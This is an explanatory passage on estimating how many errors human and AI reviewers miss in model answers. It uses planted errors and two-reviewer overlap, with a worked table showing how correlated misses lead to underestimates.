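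Planting errors also makes errors more common, so the prevalence effect may lead reviewers to catch a larger share of them during the test than in ordinary work. This does not bias the estimate of the total as long as reviewers become equally alert to planted and real errors.

A developer cannot ethically plant false medical advice in answers to real users. Paid reviewers who know that some errors are deliberate are a better choice, although they may catch a different share of the errors than users would.

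### Estimating missed errors with two reviewers

The other method, described earlier for court filings, needs no planted errors. If one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second reviewer found half of the first's errors. This suggests that the second reviewer's 30 errors are about half of the total, which would be about 60. The two lists contain 50 different errors, leaving about 10 that neither reviewer found.

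As with the court filings, the estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, because their lists then overlap more.

The size of this effect depends on the correlation φ between the reviewers' successes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. If there are N errors and the reviewers find shares p and q of them, the expected number on both lists is

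N × (pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))).

Shi and colleagues provide realistic values for φ. Whether a group of unaided people got an item right correlated at about 0.41 with whether a model did. For Sonnet and Gemini, the correlation was 0.60. The table applies these values to an invented case with 120 real errors, of which one reviewer finds 40 and the other 30.

| Correlation | Errors on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
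|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.41 (person and model) | 20 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.60 (two models) | 25 | 49 | 3 | 75 |

The second row has the same lists as the first example, with 40 errors on one, 30 on the other and 20 on both. In that example, the reviewers seemed to have missed only 10 errors. With a correlation of 0.41, one would expect the same lists if they had missed 70. Two models would seem to have missed only three errors when they had missed 75.

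These correlations are only a guide, because they cover success on every test item, not just success in finding errors in wrong answers. The correlation could be higher or lower on a developer's own data. It could even be negative if the reviewers specialise, for example if one checks arguments and the other references, and the estimated total would then be too high.

A person and a model still make a better pair than two models if the person does not see the model's verdict first. In Shi's study, people's errors overlapped more with the model's when the model helped them. If a developer gives a reviewer a model's suggestions and then compares the reviewer's list with that model's list, the agreement may look reassuring only because the reviewer has copied the model's mistakes.

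Combining the two methods removes the need to assume that the reviewers find errors independently. The developer plants 100 errors and counts how many both reviewers miss. If both miss 58, together they found 42% of the planted errors. If they also found 50 real errors between them, those are about 42% of the real errors, so the total is again close to 120. The planted errors must still be about as hard to find as the real ones.
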